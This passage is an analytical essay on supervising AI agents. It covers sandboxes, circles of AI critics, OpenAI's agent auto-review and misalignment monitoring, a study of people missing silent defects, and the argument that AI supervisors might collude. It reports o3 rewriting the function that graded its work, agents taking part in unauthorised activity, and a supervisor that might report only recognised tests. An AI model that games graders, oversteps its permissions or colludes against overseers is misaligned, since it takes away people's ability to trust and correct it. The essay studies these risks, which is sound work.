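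Real-world results can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, and the business lost money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a second attempt, with better models and another AI agent as "CEO". The business did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Nobody had to evaluate the CEO's reasoning to see that something had gone wrong, but by then the money was gone. Finding out that late is tolerable with a vending machine, but not when the mistake can't be undone.

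Software also has an equivalent of Hurwicz's tyre-slashing spikes, the sandbox, which is a restricted environment that limits what an agent can do, whatever it intends. By default, the sandbox for OpenAI's coding agent Codex lets it read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, and it needs permission for anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. A sandbox can stop the coding agent from emailing customers' card numbers to a stranger, but not from writing a bad billing patch, because that is an ordinary edit to a file it is allowed to change.

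All of these reduce how much judgement the company needs, and fatigue and bribery don't affect them. But somebody still has to choose the theorem, write the test, decide which results to watch and set the limits of the sandbox. If an AI makes those choices, the company again has to decide who checks that AI.

### Supervisors that check one another

Overseers could also form a circle. Strulovici describes a version that Hurwicz proposed, in which B monitors A, C monitors how well B does so, and A monitors C. Three overseers are then enough to leave nobody unchecked.

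Strulovici objects that each member of the circle has some indirect control over its own monitor, which makes collusion easier. A can go easy on C, C on B, and B on A. Real institutions rarely let people monitor their own monitors, even indirectly.

A circle of AI supervisors could fail without any such deal. Suppose three models all treat subscriptions as monthly. The critic approves the faulty patch, another model approves the critic's report, and the coding agent finds nothing wrong with that model's work, so annual customers still pay twice. This is a realistic failure because capable models share many of their mistakes.

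Models that check each other can still catch mistakes that only one of them makes. Meta-verifiers, for example, remove invented faults from a critic's report. But the models' agreement can't show that the whole group is right. To check that, the company needs information from outside the group, such as a planted fault, a customer's complaint or an engineer's own reading of the code.

### How much reaches a person?

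Most companies that use AI supervisors still describe a person as the final check. At OpenAI, that person sees very little of what the agents do. Codex used to stop and ask its user before taking any action outside the sandbox, unless the user had switched off the restrictions. Trębacz and colleagues found that the constant requests pushed people toward switching them off, which left no check at all. OpenAI therefore gave the approvals to a second agent. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the results were:

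| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewing agent | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

This is probably safer than no restrictions, and the user can consider three requests much more carefully than 720. But the user sees only actions that the reviewing agent has stopped. If one of the 713 approvals was a mistake, this process gives nobody a reason to look at it.

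OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. In March 2026, the news site IT Brief UK reported that the monitoring system had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations, or fewer than one session in 10,000, set off a moderate alert, and OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed them. Many were deliberate tests by staff, and none reached the highest severity level.

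The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and others. This is encouraging, but it is not a demanding test because employees can report only what they notice. By October 2026, OpenAI had four automated layers before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. It also audits current internal traffic, which could reveal cases the monitors missed.

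Even an investigation led by people can depend on AI, as the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents did.

### How well do people check?

A person who does look at the work may still miss the problem. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

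Participants submitted 43 of the 71 usable silent-defect tasks with the defect still in the code. For 34 of those, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how much progress they made.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as running the example again | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
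| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the study required, but their extra checks often couldn't have exposed the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code, and so relied on the system they were supposed to be judging.

Skill and time both seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. After seeing their results from the first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of the defects in the next three, up from 28%.

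A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the drop is uncertain. If it is real, planting a fault in one patch out of twenty would do little to keep human reviewers alert, though it would still measure how many faults they catch.

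These were short exercises with nothing at stake. The silent defects varied greatly in difficulty, and participants fixed 75% of those in the billing task but only 8% in another. Professional reviewers might do better on code they know well, or worse on a change spread over many files. The study also had no group that worked without an agent, so it can't show whether using agents makes people worse at checking.

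*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents makes people less able to oversee them. An agent asks for approval so often that its user stops paying attention to the requests. The user also gets less practice at the work, and so becomes less able to spot a problem or take over. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described how operators of automated systems lose the skills they will need if the automation fails.

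Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread through training. Developers often train their models on people's feedback, so careless approvals could teach an agent that the approved behaviour is good. The researchers want developers to build in pauses at important decisions and make it easier to see what an agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep their skills.

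Their position paper draws on many other studies, some of which cover older kinds of automation or rely on users' self-reports. It makes a decline plausible but doesn't measure how fast reviewers of coding agents lose their skills. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and success at fixing silent defects, but their study had only 36 participants and could easily have missed one.

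### Accountability without reading everything

A person who can't find every fault can still be accountable for the result. A head of billing who has to answer for double charges has a reason to pay for good tests, have engineers read a random sample of approved patches, and stop the coding agent if complaints increase, none of which requires reading every patch.

Rahman's model also shows why someone outside the pair has to be in charge. If the monitor chose when the worker should shirk, it would know the answers in advance. If the worker were in charge, it could avoid paying the monitor's wage by ignoring its own secret requests to shirk. So neither the critic nor the coding agent can run the planted-fault scheme. Another AI could, but the company would need a reason to trust it.

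Accountability works only if it is clear who is responsible. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that its rules fit poorly with agents designed to work largely on their own. Many agents may not count as high-risk, and the EU has delayed the duties for those that do until December 2027 or August 2028. The Act also assumes that responsibility divides neatly between the company that makes the model, the company that builds a system around it and the company that uses it. If a customer is charged twice, each company could plausibly blame another. Naming a responsible person provides someone to blame, but it doesn't provide oversight unless that person has the time, information and authority to stop the agent.

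### Would AI supervisors cooperate against people?

Everything so far assumes that AI supervisors might be mistaken, lazy or badly trained. More seriously, they might side with the systems they supervise. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that capable enough AIs probably would.

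Yudkowsky and Soares, prominent critics of attempts to build superhuman AI, compare the plan to have AIs oversee other AIs to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children use a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who informs on the others. This may work, but only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. They can then gain more by sharing the treasure among themselves than by informing on each other.

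Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be most tempted to cooperate with each other when people use them to work out how to make a superintelligence that serves human interests. If that work succeeds, AIs with other aims lose their chance to control the future, so they have the most to gain from cooperating just before it does. Yudkowsky and Soares also pose a dilemma. The supervisor has to be capable enough to see through the worker's tricks, but a supervisor that capable might itself betray the people relying on it.

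Yudkowsky and Soares's argument resembles Strulovici's theorem. Both depend on the assumptions that monitors are selfish and can make deals with those they monitor, and that people can offer only limited rewards for honesty. The argument doesn't apply if a supervisor has no aims that conflict with its instructions, or if it can't make a deal with the worker that it can rely on. Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers don't know how to give AIs good aims, and that AIs will find ways to communicate that people can't easily detect.

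Steinhardt, whose plans for specialised oversight assistants came up earlier, offers a way out of the dilemma. When a reader pointed out that his plan seemed to assume that the AIs involved were not scheming, he replied that he hoped a powerful enough supervisor would catch a scheming worker. He added that the supervisor can be much smaller than the most advanced models, which should make it less likely to develop strange properties of its own. Specialised training would make up for its size, so it could be very good at finding faults without being capable enough in general to scheme.

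The evidence for this reply, such as Transluce's explanation assistant and critics like Caddie's, mostly shows that a small model can be good at a narrow supervisory task. It doesn't show that the model would stay loyal, or that it could catch a much more capable worker that was trying to deceive it. A frozen critic can fail even when the worker isn't trying to deceive it, if training rewards the worker for whatever the critic approves. Using the supervisor only for audits would give the worker less opportunity to learn the supervisor's weaknesses, but the supervisor could no longer help train better behaviour.

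A small supervisor may not be independent either. Developers often make small models by distillation from larger ones, and the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this can sometimes pass on the larger model's traits. In contrast to Steinhardt's approach, OpenAI has mainly used its most powerful models as monitors, because the misbehaviour it sees most often is an excessive drive to finish the task. Its researchers agree that collusion is a concern, and they have several monitors, including older models, read each session.

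Current models often report one another. In Hall and Thompson's tests, every auditor, including a later OpenAI model, caught OpenAI's o3 rewriting the function that graded its work. The incident at OpenAI is less reassuring. A large group of agents took part in unauthorised activity together, and an AI analyst later described some of it too charitably, though perhaps only because it believed what it read.

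None of this refutes Yudkowsky and Soares, because their prediction is about AIs powerful enough to succeed. Until AIs are that powerful, reporting on others could be the best choice even for a supervisor that would later change sides. Tests with planted misconduct can't settle the question by themselves, because a supervisor waiting for a real opportunity would have good reason to report the cases it recognised as tests.
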